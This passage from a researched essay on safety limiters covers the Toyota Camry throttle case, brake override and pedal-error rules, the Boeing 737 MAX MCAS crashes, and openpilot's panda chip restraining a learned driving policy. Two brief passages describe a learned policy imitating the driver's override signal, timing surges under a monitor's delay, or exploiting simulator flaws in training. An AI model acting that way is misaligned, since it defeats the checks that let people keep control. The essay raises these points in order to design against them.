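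If Task X stopped, another task would go on moving the throttle motor towards the last target it had received. The pedal would have no effect, and the failsafes that should have responded would have stopped as well. Barr examined each layer of protection for this case:

| Protection | Where it ran | Weakness that Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of critical values | Main processor's memory | None for the target throttle angle |
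| 18-degree limit, fuel cut and other failsafe modes | Task X | Stopped with Task X |
| Watchdog timer, which resets a stalled processor | Main processor | Could not detect that most tasks had stopped |
| Three "system guards" | Monitor chip | Had no reading of what the driver wanted once Task X had stopped |
| Brake echo check | Monitor chip | Acted only when the driver pressed or released the brake |

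The Camry's system guards could check that the valve was following its command, but not that the command matched what the driver had asked for. The German monitor has the same limitation when a torque request comes from another control unit. The Camry's guards had this limitation even when the request came from the pedal, because they relied on Task X to interpret the pedal signal.

The brake echo check sent the state of the brake pedal to the main processor and back. If the pedal moved and the main processor failed to report the change, the monitor chip closed the throttle about 200 milliseconds later and stalled the engine after about three seconds. But if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the check did nothing until the driver released the pedal completely, which a driver in a runaway car would be very unlikely to do.

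Barr's team tested this in cars by deliberately stopping tasks. In one test, with the brake lightly pressed, a Camry accelerated past its cruise-control setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds. The team also stopped each of the 24 tasks in turn. For 15 of them, there was at least one test in which no protection detected that the task had stopped. Testing every combination was impractical because 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped give 2²⁴ cases, or more than 16 million.

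Barr argued that the monitor chip could have used a better rule, one that reset the ECU if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already received the necessary signals and had room for the instructions, so the rule would not have raised the cost of each car.

### The case against the experts' theory of the crash

None of this shows that Task X stopped on the exit ramp in Oklahoma. Barr testified that it more likely than not did, which is the standard of proof in an American civil trial. He accepted that he could not identify the particular defect with certainty, and explained that restarting the car would erase the evidence. Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, called the accusations against Toyota's engineers "highly questionable" and warned other programmers that the same could happen to them.

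The technical objection is that the danger of Task X stopping depended on where the driver's foot was at that moment. The task recalculated the throttle target every 8 milliseconds, and if it stopped, the throttle would stay at the last target.

If Bookout's foot was on the accelerator, the throttle would have stayed open, but the brake echo check would have closed it as soon as she moved to the brake. The check closed the throttle in every test of this sequence that Barr discussed at the trial. He said the check was not fully reliable, but gave the jury no specific reason.

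Suppose instead that her foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped. The echo check would not have acted, but it would not have been needed. To reach the brake, she must have lifted her foot off the accelerator, and in the time that takes, Task X would have run many times and set the throttle to idle. If it had then stopped, the throttle would have stayed at idle and the brakes would have stopped the car. This possibility fits the accepted facts better, because Bookout had braked to leave the highway and the trouble began on a ramp about a thousand feet long. If Task X had stopped while her foot was between the pedals, it would have had to do so within a few milliseconds to leave the throttle open.

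The plaintiffs' theory therefore also requires the target throttle angle to have changed to a large value at about the time that Task X stopped, while Bookout was braking. Barr offered this as an alternative. The target had no second copy, so nothing would have caught the change. He compared memory corruption to ricocheting bullets, which can hit several places. His critics reply that he identified no bug that altered the target and no evidence that the two memory locations were near each other. If the two corruptions were unrelated, they were very unlikely to coincide.

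This objection leaves the theory possible but makes "more likely than not" hard to defend on the software evidence alone. Barr also relied on an accident expert's calculation that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, and on eyewitness testimony that an alert driver was using the brakes. He noted that many people who pump the brakes never lift their foot fully, which would have kept the echo check from acting. This habit might explain why an open throttle stayed open, but not how it opened.

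Safety engineers were divided too. In the mailing-list thread *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, one contributor accepted that Toyota's software lacked quality but thought Barr's demonstration with cruise control "very hard to imagine as relevant to the crash". In another thread, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, a participant answered that Toyota had had every opportunity to challenge the experts in detail and had not done so. That is a fair point about the trial, but a weak defence by Toyota's lawyers doesn't show whether the throttle malfunctioned.

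### The evidence for the wrong pedal

Toyota's explanation had a precedent in the 1980s, when owners of the Audi 5000 reported unintended acceleration at a rate of 556 per 100,000 cars, against 28 for all makes. According to the National Academies review, government investigators tested the car's mechanical and electronic systems. Drivers often said that the engine had raced and the brakes had failed at the same moment. The investigators could find no combination of faults that would cause both and leave no trace, and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. They suspected that an unfamiliar pedal layout contributed, and that surges from a defective idle control had startled some drivers.

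The Silver Book, a wider study from 1989, reached much the same conclusion about cars that had been standing still or moving slowly. In its tests, cruise-control modules ran for months under varying temperature, power supply and electrical interference, and showed only momentary malfunctions.

The best evidence that drivers were confusing the pedals came from a lock that many carmakers fitted in the 1990s, which keeps an automatic gearbox in park until the driver presses the brake. Reports of cars surging in driveways and car parks then fell substantially. Faulty engines would not explain the fall, because the lock did nothing to the engine.

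Most of this evidence concerns cars starting from rest or moving at low speed, but Bookout was coming off a highway. NHTSA sorts complaints using criteria from the Silver Book and does not consider itself responsible for proving that electronics are sound. If a rare electronic fault left no trace in a slow-moving car, the agency would probably have classified the case as driver error.

A recording of the pedals would have decided between the two accounts. A contributor to the first of those mailing-list threads claimed that the car's crash recorder showed the accelerator pressed and the brake released, and another asked for a supporting document. According to NASA, the 2005 Camry's recorder did not collect data from before a crash, so such a document is unlikely to exist. The skid marks don't decide between the accounts either. If the parking brake made them, they show that Bookout was trying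 to stop, but not where her right foot was or how far the throttle was open.

### What the wiring shows whatever caused the crash

Whether Toyota's checks were independent depends on which parts they shared with the throttle program. Anyone with the circuit diagram and the code can find that out without knowing what caused the crash. Both pedal signals passed through one input block. If Barr read the code correctly, the failsafe modes also ran in the same task as the throttle calculation. A design can have a single point of failure even if that flaw did not cause a particular accident.

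According to Koopman, Toyota's software expert argued that the failsafes would catch any "realistic" fault and that no realistic fault explained the crash. The expert did not claim that the checks were fully separate. His argument is about probability and requires a list of the faults that count as realistic. Koopman rejected such lists on principle and held that any shared part makes a safety-critical system unsafe. Koopman's rule is stricter than some engineers would accept. The German design, for example, also keeps the controller and its torque check on one processor, with a watchdog chip to test the processor. Barr's finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns a specific failure that his team reproduced in cars.

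EE Journal (2013) summarized the experts' findings as Toyota's programmers "got sloppy". NASA's tools had found more than 7,000 breaches of a common set of coding rules, and Barr later counted over 80,000 against the full set. Such breaches make bugs more likely, but they do not show how far a fault could spread. The tasks' access to data is more relevant to containment. Every task could reach 82% of the program's data, so an error in one task could corrupt values that another depended on.

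The argument about realistic faults is much weaker for a learned controller. Engineers can estimate how often a memory bit flips, but they have no comparable estimate of how often a neural network will respond badly to a situation nobody tested. Koopman's assumption that anything inside a region may go wrong in any way suits a network better, because it lets engineers design a limiter without predicting the network's mistakes. To restrain a network reliably, the Camry's fuel cut would need a processor separate from the network's, its own reading of the pedal, and its own means of cutting the fuel.

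## Limiters that overrule the person: brake override, pedal-error control and the Boeing 737 MAX

A limiter with its own processor, sensors and way of cutting the fuel can still conflict with the commands of the person at the controls, so its designers have to decide in advance which takes priority. Carmakers have chosen differently for different mistakes, and Boeing's choice in the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

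### When both pedals are down

Brake override handles the simplest case, a conflict between pedals. If the ECU reads both the brake and the accelerator as pressed, it ignores the accelerator and cuts engine power. The brake is better evidence of what the driver wants because a loose mat can hold down an accelerator, but hardly anything except a foot presses a brake. Strictly speaking, the ECU is choosing between two commands from the same person, and it follows the one that is less dangerous if it is a mistake.

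NHTSA proposed in April 2012 to require brake override in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) with electronic throttles. Its administrator, David Strickland, credited the studies that followed the Toyota complaints, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Proposes Brake Control Standard to Curb Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*. The proposal was meant to let a driver with a trapped accelerator pedal stop the car with an ordinary press of the brake.

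Many of the 37 comments on the proposal were about drivers who press both pedals on purpose. In "heel-and-toe" shifting, the driver of a manual car brakes for a bend with the toes while pressing the accelerator with the heel to raise the engine's speed for a lower gear. Several commenters wanted manual cars exempted, since their drivers can disconnect the engine with the clutch. A designer can also allow such techniques by delaying the override briefly, or by having it act only if the accelerator was pressed first.

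Others objected that brake override would not help if the electronics had failed. This is fair criticism of any version that runs inside the throttle program. If Barr was right about the Camry, a brake override placed in Task X would have stopped when the rest of the task did.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in May 2019. Carmakers had voluntarily fitted brake override to every light vehicle on sale in the United States by model year 2018, and the agency saw no remaining need for a rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019) described the decision as part of the Trump administration's wider effort to remove regulations. American law still sets no minimum performance for the feature, and NHTSA is counting on carmakers not to remove it.

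The other half of the proposal would have updated the old requirement that a throttle return to idle, and it failed for a more technical reason. NHTSA had allowed engines to exceed their baseline idle by 50%, but manufacturers reported that normal idling could vary by more than that. A looser limit might have allowed enough torque to make a car hard to control. The supplier Delphi suggested capping torque at about half the maximum after a disconnection, rather than requiring a full return to idle, because a sudden loss of power can startle a driver.

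Brake override cannot help when the driver presses only the accelerator. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues examined recordings from American crashes and found signs of pedal misapplication in 4.6% of them, after weighting, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2%. Only just over an eighth of the drivers who made this error pressed both pedals during the recorded period. More than a quarter pushed the accelerator almost to the floor, and in over half the cases less than two seconds remained before the collision.

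### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

Acceleration control for pedal error goes further than brake override because it overrides the driver's only command. If someone in a stationary car floors the accelerator with a wall just ahead, the system limits engine power on the assumption that the driver meant to brake.

In September 2022, Japan asked a United Nations working party to regulate pedal-error control systems, citing crashes among drivers aged 75 and over. According to the session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), Germany's expert said the systems needed regulation because they might override the driver. The carmakers' international association said regulators had so far not accepted that simple systems such as automatic emergency braking could do this. France's expert asked how often the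 systems intervened by mistake.

The working party went ahead, and UN Regulation No. 175 entered into force on 23 June 2025 with 59 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. A briefing from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175関係）* (2025), describes the tests. The car stands still with its brake on, 1.0 metre from an obstacle in one test and 1.5 metres in another. The tester then presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle.

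Which of those two speed limits is stricter depends on the car's acceleration. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared reaches √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 metres per second, or 10.8 km/h, after 1.5 metres. A 30% reduction brings that to about 7.6 km/h, so the percentage is the stricter limit. At 4 metres per second squared, the car would reach 12.5 km/h and a 30% reduction would leave 8.7 km/h, so the 8 km/h ceiling is stricter. Impact energy varies with the square of speed, so a 30% reduction in speed removes about half of it.

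Japan adopted an extended version in January 2026. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026), the press release, compares the old and new scope:

| | Rule of June 2025 | Rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Automatic passenger cars with fewer than 10 seats | Also automatic goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Also pedestrians |
| Starting state | Stationary | Also creeping forward with the brake released |
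| New types | September 2028; imports September 2029 | September 2030 |
| Existing models still in production | No date | September 2032 |

The creep test is more lenient. According to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), a car that hits the obstacle still passes if it had begun to suppress acceleration by the moment of impact. SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) reported that the first deadline covered every automatic passenger car made after it, but the ministry's documents apply it only to new vehicle types.

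The regulation also requires a visual warning to the driver, and an indicator whenever the function is switched off. A proposed supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R175* (2025), would add a message if the system is not ready six seconds after the driver starts the car. The indicator and the message matter because a driver who relies on a limiter needs to know when it is unavailable.

### How a driver insists

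A driver sometimes has a good reason to accelerate towards an obstacle. The standard example is a car caught between the closing gates of a railway crossing, where stopping is dangerous and the gate may set off the system. Carmakers let the driver regain control in different ways. According to Toyota's manual for the Prius, automatic braking ends after about two seconds, or when the driver presses the brake, and pressing the accelerator again lets the car move forward. Honda's *Low Speed Braking Control* tells the driver to press the brake, which switches the intervention off, and then drive on.

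A driver who believes their right foot is on the brake, and feels the car still moving, is quite likely to press the same pedal again, so both a determined driver and a confused one might make Toyota's second press. Pressing the brake is a better test, because a driver who can find the brake on purpose has shown that they know which pedal is which. It also stops the car if the driver was confused after all.

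Some systems try to recognise a pedal error without looking for an obstacle. Honda's throttle control used to act only when something was close to the car. Honda's *Unintended Acceleration Mitigation* describes a newer function that responds to a sudden press of the accelerator on an open road. Toyota (2020) used data from connected cars to identify abnormal pedal use. SoraNews24 lists signs that such a system may use to infer that the driver pressed the accelerator on purpose, including a recent press of the brake, a turn signal and driving uphill. These signs are only indirect evidence of intent, since a driver could signal a turn and then hit the wrong pedal.

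The argument for using clues is that the regulation's own trigger covers so few cases. Transport Canada examined recordings from 14 real pedal-error crashes. A UN session report on a November 2025 meeting, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, says that only a few would have required a system to act under Regulation 175. GlobalAutoRegs' later summary, *ACPE* (2026), puts the number at zero. Either figure suggests that a car could pass the test and do nothing in most real cases. This is probably because drivers confuse the pedals throughout a journey, not only when setting off or parking, as TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study* reports. Transport Canada has proposed studying obstacles more than 1.5 metres away.

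By May 2026 no vehicle had a certificate under the regulation, according to a suppliers' list on GlobalAutoRegs, although many already had systems of this kind. Pressure to make these systems act in more situations is likely to grow. Asia Business Daily's *Pedal Misapplication Accidents Surge 2.3 Times in Five Years* (2026) reports that an insurer's research institute counted 153 suspected pedal-error crashes in South Korea in 2025, up from 66 in 2021, and that deaths rose from 15 to 51. But a system that acts at higher speeds, with no obstacle in view, will also sometimes cut power when a driver is pulling out in front of a lorry.

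### MCAS: a fixed program with one sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was a fixed, non-learned program that could work against the pilots. It issued its own commands instead of limiting someone else's, so it was not strictly a limiter. It is relevant here because it could overrule a person based on a simple rule and a measurement.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines produced extra lift that made the control column too easy to pull back. Certification rules require the pull to get heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing had MCAS push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

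MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds:

0.27 × 9.3 ≈ 2.5 degrees

The pilots could interrupt and reverse this with a thumb switch on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading, and it could command up to another 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total.

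Boeing's original version of MCAS was much weaker. It was meant for steep high-speed turns, could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and required a high g-force as well as a high angle of attack. In 2016, after flight tests had revealed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. It also dropped the g-force condition, an independent check that would have kept a false angle reading from activating the system in ordinary level flight.

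Boeing's manuals for MAX pilots did not describe MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for training requirements about the system's wider range.

### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's left sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

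On earlier 737s, pulling back the column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS, which was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling. The aircraft used for flight 610 also lacked a warning that its two sensors disagreed, because Boeing's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. But the crew of flight 610 had to find that remedy while dealing with a false stall warning and unreliable speed and altitude readings, and without knowing that MCAS existed.

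Pilots knew about MCAS by 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. Flight data in the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report show that the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew switched off the electric motor, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. Electric power to the stabiliser later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again for about five seconds, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault and American investigators attributed it to a bird strike, but MCAS relied on one sensor and would have responded the same way in either case.

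Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted command within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In 2020 a congressional committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

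The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with changed software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On both accident flights, they differed by several times that much. MCAS gives only one command for each episode of high angle of attack, and pilots can always hold the nose up against it with the column alone. Pilots also use a simulator to train for a failure. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can shut off whenever they disagree because the aircraft remains flyable without it.

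### Who should prevail

Cutting the engine of a car that is barely moving usually leaves it standing safely where it is. Pushing down the nose of an aircraft close to the ground has no comparable resting point. A rough calculation shows how much this should affect the decision to overrule someone. Let *p* be the probability that the person's command is a mistake. Overruling is worthwhile when

*p* × (harm from obeying a mistake) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from blocking a correct command)

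Suppose that hitting a wall does 99 units of harm and holding back a driver who meant to move does 1. Overruling the driver then makes sense once *p* exceeds 1%, even though at that threshold nearly all the drivers it stops meant to move. On the railway crossing, holding the driver back may do as much harm as hitting the wall, which raises the threshold to 50%. The same is true of an aircraft in which either error can be fatal. A pilot who has trimmed the nose up 20 times in a row is very unlikely to be doing so by mistake, but MCAS did not count these inputs and so could not use them to lower its estimate of *p*.

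The redesign changes both sides of this inequality. Comparing the sensors prevents MCAS from acting on poor evidence that the pilot is wrong. Limiting its total authority reduces the harm if it still acts wrongly, because the pilots can still fly the aircraft. The original 0.6-degree version had some of this second protection, but Boeing gave it up to solve a handling problem.

A person should not always be able to overrule a limiter immediately. Pedal-error control would be useless if drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator harder, because that is what a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake does. The person needs an override that someone making the mistake is unlikely to trigger, such as pressing the brake in Honda's system. The override also has to work in the time available, which the 737 MAX's hand wheel did not.

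If a car has a learned policy, its designers must also prevent the policy from using the driver's method of overriding the limiter. Suppose a second press of the accelerator restores full power. If the policy sends its requests along the same path as the pedal, it could learn to imitate that second press, just as it could learn to keep its surges shorter than the torque monitor's delay. A brake pedal wired directly to the limiter avoids this, provided the policy cannot imitate the pedal's signal.

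## openpilot: a learned driving policy behind fixed actuator limits

In openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by the American company comma.ai, a neural network steers the car and a small fixed program on a separate chip can block the network's commands. Among working systems with a learned policy, openpilot is the closest counterpart to the throttle monitor. The fixed program reads the brake pedal from the car's own wiring, so the driver can take back control whatever the network outputs.

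The software is open source and runs on a device behind the windscreen. It provides lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. *comma.ai openpilot*, an outside analysis, reports more than 20,000 users and 325 car models, and dates version 0.11 to 17 March 2026.

### Training the policy on generated video

The policy in version 0.11 receives camera images and produces two numbers, the curvature of the path the car should follow and the acceleration it should have. No engineer wrote rules for staying in a lane. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) explains the training method, which comma.ai has since extended.

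A network trained to copy recorded human driving has few examples of how to recover from drifting, because human drivers seldom drift to the edge of a lane. A small steering error takes the network into an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one. Goff and colleagues gave a policy of this kind 24 simulated tests of settling into a lane, and it passed five. Two policies trained in simulators passed all 24. Yet the copying policy had predicted the paths of recorded drivers slightly more accurately than either of them, so accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to how well it would drive.

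A policy needs a simulator that responds to its steering in order to practise. comma.ai uses a world model, a second neural network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. According to the company's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the current world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or nearly five years. The policy drives through video that this model generates. The model also receives images from a few seconds later in the real drive. At each step it computes how a human would get from the car's present position to the position in those later images, and the policy learns to predict the result.

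An earlier simulator warped real images to show the road from a slightly different position. The distortion grew as the car moved away from the recorded path, and the policy learned to use it as a clue to the right steering. Such a policy can score well in training by relying on a clue that is absent on a real road. Goff and colleagues added noise to limit how much image information reached the part of the policy that chooses actions. comma.ai now expects that a policy smaller than its simulator won't learn to exploit the simulator's flaws in this way.

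Some parts of openpilot are still more conventional. The network that extracts features from the images is trained on recorded driving. Drivers can also let an ordinary cruise-control program control the car's speed, though the steering still comes from the learned policy.

### From the network to the steering motor

*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), a set of independent notes on the software, traces a command through the system:

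1. The cameras take 20 images a second, from which the policy calculates a curvature and an acceleration.
2. A control program, running 100 times a second, converts these into a steering torque or angle and a request to speed up or slow down.
3. Another program packs the requests into messages for the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's control units communicate.
4. A microcontroller called the panda checks each message and either passes it on or blocks it.
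5. The car's own steering, engine and brake units carry out the messages that get through.

The panda enforces the limits, using rules written in C that comma.ai keeps in a separate project called opendbc. According to the project's own description, *opendbc*, a wiring harness splits one of the car's buses so that openpilot's messages can replace those of the factory lane-keeping and cruise systems. When the panda powers up, it sends nothing until the software selects a set of rules for the particular car. The independent notes add that the panda also stops sending messages if it no longer receives a regular "heartbeat" signal from the main computer.

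The most important rule is that the panda blocks any message that would steer the car or speed it up while a yes-or-no value, "controls allowed", is false. The value becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control, and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a version in which pressing the accelerator also cancelled control, unless the user had changed a setting. The company's current statement, *Safety*, mentions only the brake and the cancel button.

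This arrangement provides much of the separation that Koopman found missing in the Camry. The panda has its own processor and reads the driver's actions from the car's messages without going through the main computer. It can stop a command by not passing it on. If the program that runs the policy crashes, the panda's checks keep running.

### What the panda permits

While control is allowed, the panda limits how large each command may be and how quickly it may change. The details depend on what the car's own units accept. Ford's steering takes a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend in metres. One published version of the Ford rules sets these limits:

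| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² |
| Curvature | 0.02, a bend with a radius of 50 metres |
| Gap between commanded and measured curvature, above 10 m/s | 0.002 |
| Increase in curvature from one message to the next | 0.0002 at 5 m/s, falling to 0.0001 at 25 m/s and above |
| Decrease in curvature from one message to the next | 0.000225 at 5 m/s, falling to 0.00015 at 25 m/s and above |

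The cap on curvature offers no protection at motorway speed. A car's sideways acceleration is its speed squared times the curvature, so at 30 m/s (108 km/h) the cap would allow

30² × 0.02 = 18 m/s²

This is nearly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so in practice the other two limits restrict the steering. A gap of 0.002 amounts to 1.8 m/s² at that speed, and the command needs at least 20 messages to move that far from straight ahead. But the measured curvature rises as the car begins to turn, and the permitted range rises with it, so these limits slow a wrong turn but don't prevent it.

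The panda calculates the measured curvature by dividing the car's rate of turn by its speed. A wrong speed would make the check unreliable, so the panda reads the speed from both the brake unit and the engine unit, and withdraws permission if the two readings differ by more than 2 m/s. The original MCAS did not cross-check its sensor input in this way.

The Ford rules also close several bypasses. Besides curvature, Ford's steering message contains fields for the car's offset from its path, its angle to the path and the rate at which the curvature changes. A policy could steer with any of them, so the panda blocks the message unless all three are zero. The acceleration message contains a bit that would stop the brake unit from responding to Ford's own emergency braking system, and the panda blocks every message in which that bit is set.

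Toyota's steering usually accepts a torque command. openpilot's Toyota code keeps that command between −1,500 and 1,500 units and within 350 units of the torque reported by the steering motor. An early version also required at least 1.5 seconds for the torque to rise from zero to its maximum. For acceleration, the control program requests no more than 1.5 m/s², although the panda would allow 2.0. The gap keeps requests in ordinary driving below the panda's limit, much as Bosch's lower torque limit reduces requests before they reach the upper limit and are treated as faults.

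### Nine-tenths of a second

comma.ai chose these limits to give the driver time to react. *Safety* sets two main requirements: the driver must be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to respond. The company takes its actuator limits from two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. It calculates that a car steering as hard as the sideways limits allow would take 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre to the side.

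At 30 m/s, the car travels 27 metres in that time. A typical motorway lane leaves slightly less than a metre on each side of a car in the middle, so after 0.9 seconds the car is crossing the line. If the sideways acceleration, *a*, is constant, then

1 = ½ × *a* × 0.9², so *a* ≈ 2.5 m/s²

By then the car is moving sideways at about 2.2 m/s, and it covers the second metre in only about 0.4 seconds. A driver who needs 1.3 seconds to notice the fault and act will be 2 metres out of position, possibly alongside a lorry.

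The driver can correct the steering without braking first. In 2018 comma.ai's instructions for adding new cars required that a driver be able to correct unwanted steering with less than 3 Nm of extra torque on the wheel, which takes little effort. A driver already holding the wheel might feel the pull and resist it well before the car reaches the line, but 0.9 seconds is very little time for a driver with both hands off the wheel to react.

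### Tests for the limiter and freedom to change the network

The safety code must meet stricter standards than the rest of openpilot. It must follow MISRA C, the family of coding rules that Toyota's throttle software broke thousands of times. Automatic tools check this whenever someone proposes a change. Each supported car variant has its own tests, and together the tests must run every line of the safety code.

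A test can run a line of code without detecting an error in it, so comma.ai uses mutation testing. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and checks that a test fails each time. For version 0.11, the company wrote its own mutation tester and cut the running time from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. It also stopped testing every possible value, because the panda's checks compare a number with a threshold and a mistake will normally show up in values just above and below it.

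An engineer can state exactly what the panda should do with a braking request of 3.6 m/s², so its response can be tested. No comparable test exists for the policy, since the 24 lane tests cover only 24 starting situations. Tests of the panda can't show whether 3.5 m/s² was a sensible limit, or whether a particular car's brakes will respond as expected.

The panda's rules refer only to messages, pedal signals and the car's movement, so comma.ai can replace the policy without changing them. It has done so repeatedly, replacing a hand-written planning program with a learned one in 2025 and changing how the policy was trained in 2026. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* invites users to alter the networks, tuning and sensors, on the grounds that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network".

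If users alter the limiter's safety code, their version of openpilot may not use the openpilot name and must still pass the full set of safety tests. comma.ai bans violators from its servers, but it cannot stop them from driving with the modified code because the software is open.

### A steering mode that no outside limiter could make safe

The panda works partly because the car's steering unit contains a second limiter. Electric power steering uses a motor of around one horsepower, which can overpower a driver's arms. When the steering unit receives a lane-keeping message, it applies the manufacturer's own torque limit, which usually depends on the car's speed. This limit would normally restrict an excessive request even if the panda let it through.

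Many cars also have a parking mode, in which the steering unit allows much more torque because the car is barely moving. Some experimenters who wanted stronger steering on the road considered using this mode at higher speeds. They would have to send the steering unit a false speed of, say, 5 mph, and it would then apply parking torque on a motorway. comma.ai tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, and the engineer who later described the test thought the car was going to flip.

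In comma.ai's view, no limiter outside the steering unit could make this safe, even on a chip that met level D of the car industry's safety scale, which the panda does not. An outside limiter could monitor the steering angle and block commands when the wheel turned too fast. But it would rely entirely on an angle sensor that the carmaker did not design for safety-critical use and that can fail in ways comma.ai cannot predict. A properly designed limiter inside the steering unit would calculate how fast the wheel is turning from how the unit drives its own motor.

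The false speed also disables the steering unit's limiter, which is better placed than the panda's. The unit still follows its table of permitted torques, but it uses the row for the wrong speed. The panda would then have to limit the torque from further away and with a worse sensor. It restricts numbers in messages, and the torque that a given number produces depends on the steering unit's mode and the speed the unit has received. comma.ai therefore uses only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance.

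The company also avoids torque interceptors, which change the signal from the sensor that measures the driver's effort at the wheel. The power steering then responds as if the driver had applied a different effort. Waymo steered its early self-driving cars this way, and comma.ai accepts that engineers with experience of level D systems can do it safely. But the steering unit can't distinguish such a command from the driver's own, which removes one of the simplest bases for giving the driver priority.

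### What the driver has to supply

comma.ai's claim about the neural network holds in a narrow sense. If the policy asks for a violent swerve, the panda restricts the request, and the driver can cancel it with the brake. In 2018 the company classified everything on the main computer as a matter of quality. On this view, choosing a bad path is poor driving but not a safety failure, because the driver is watching and can correct it.

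Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the policy doesn't react and commands zero acceleration. Zero is within the limits, so the panda passes the message on. It has no rule that requires braking, and blocking the message wouldn't help, because the car would keep rolling. The German torque monitor has the same weakness when it accepts a torque request from another control unit.

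comma.ai warns drivers about this. Its list of *Limitations* says that openpilot may not steer around pedestrians, children or stopped vehicles, and that it can't brake hard enough for some emergencies. At the Ford limit of 3.5 m/s², a car needs

15² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 32 metres

to stop from 15 m/s. At 8 m/s², which a car can manage on a dry road, it needs 14 metres. The braking limit therefore restrains a policy that correctly identifies the pedestrian as well as one that brakes for a shadow. There is a good reason for it, since sudden braking on a clear road can cause a collision from behind. The factory emergency brake may still act, and the Ford rules protect it, but that is a separate system with its own limitations.

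The claim also relies on the fallback. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that in a driver-assistance system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is nearly true on a straight, empty road, but on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stops steering and goes straight at 30 m/s will be a metre off course after about 32 metres, or just over a second. The driver has about as long to react in the worst permitted swerve. comma.ai recognised the danger in its 2018 instructions, which required at least a second of reaction time after a loss of steering in a turn. When the panda stops sending messages, it hands control to the driver, which is safe if the driver is ready to take it.

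ISO's lane-keeping standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), makes the same assumption and leaves the driver responsible for safe operation at all times. That makes watching the road the driver's job, but it doesn't ensure that the driver does it.

comma.ai tries to keep drivers attentive with a camera that faces them. A neural network estimates where the driver is looking and whether the driver is holding a phone, and the device sounds warnings. This network runs on the main computer, outside the panda. *Limitations* warns that it cannot always tell when a driver is tired or inattentive, and that darkness, bright light or a face partly out of view can interfere with it.

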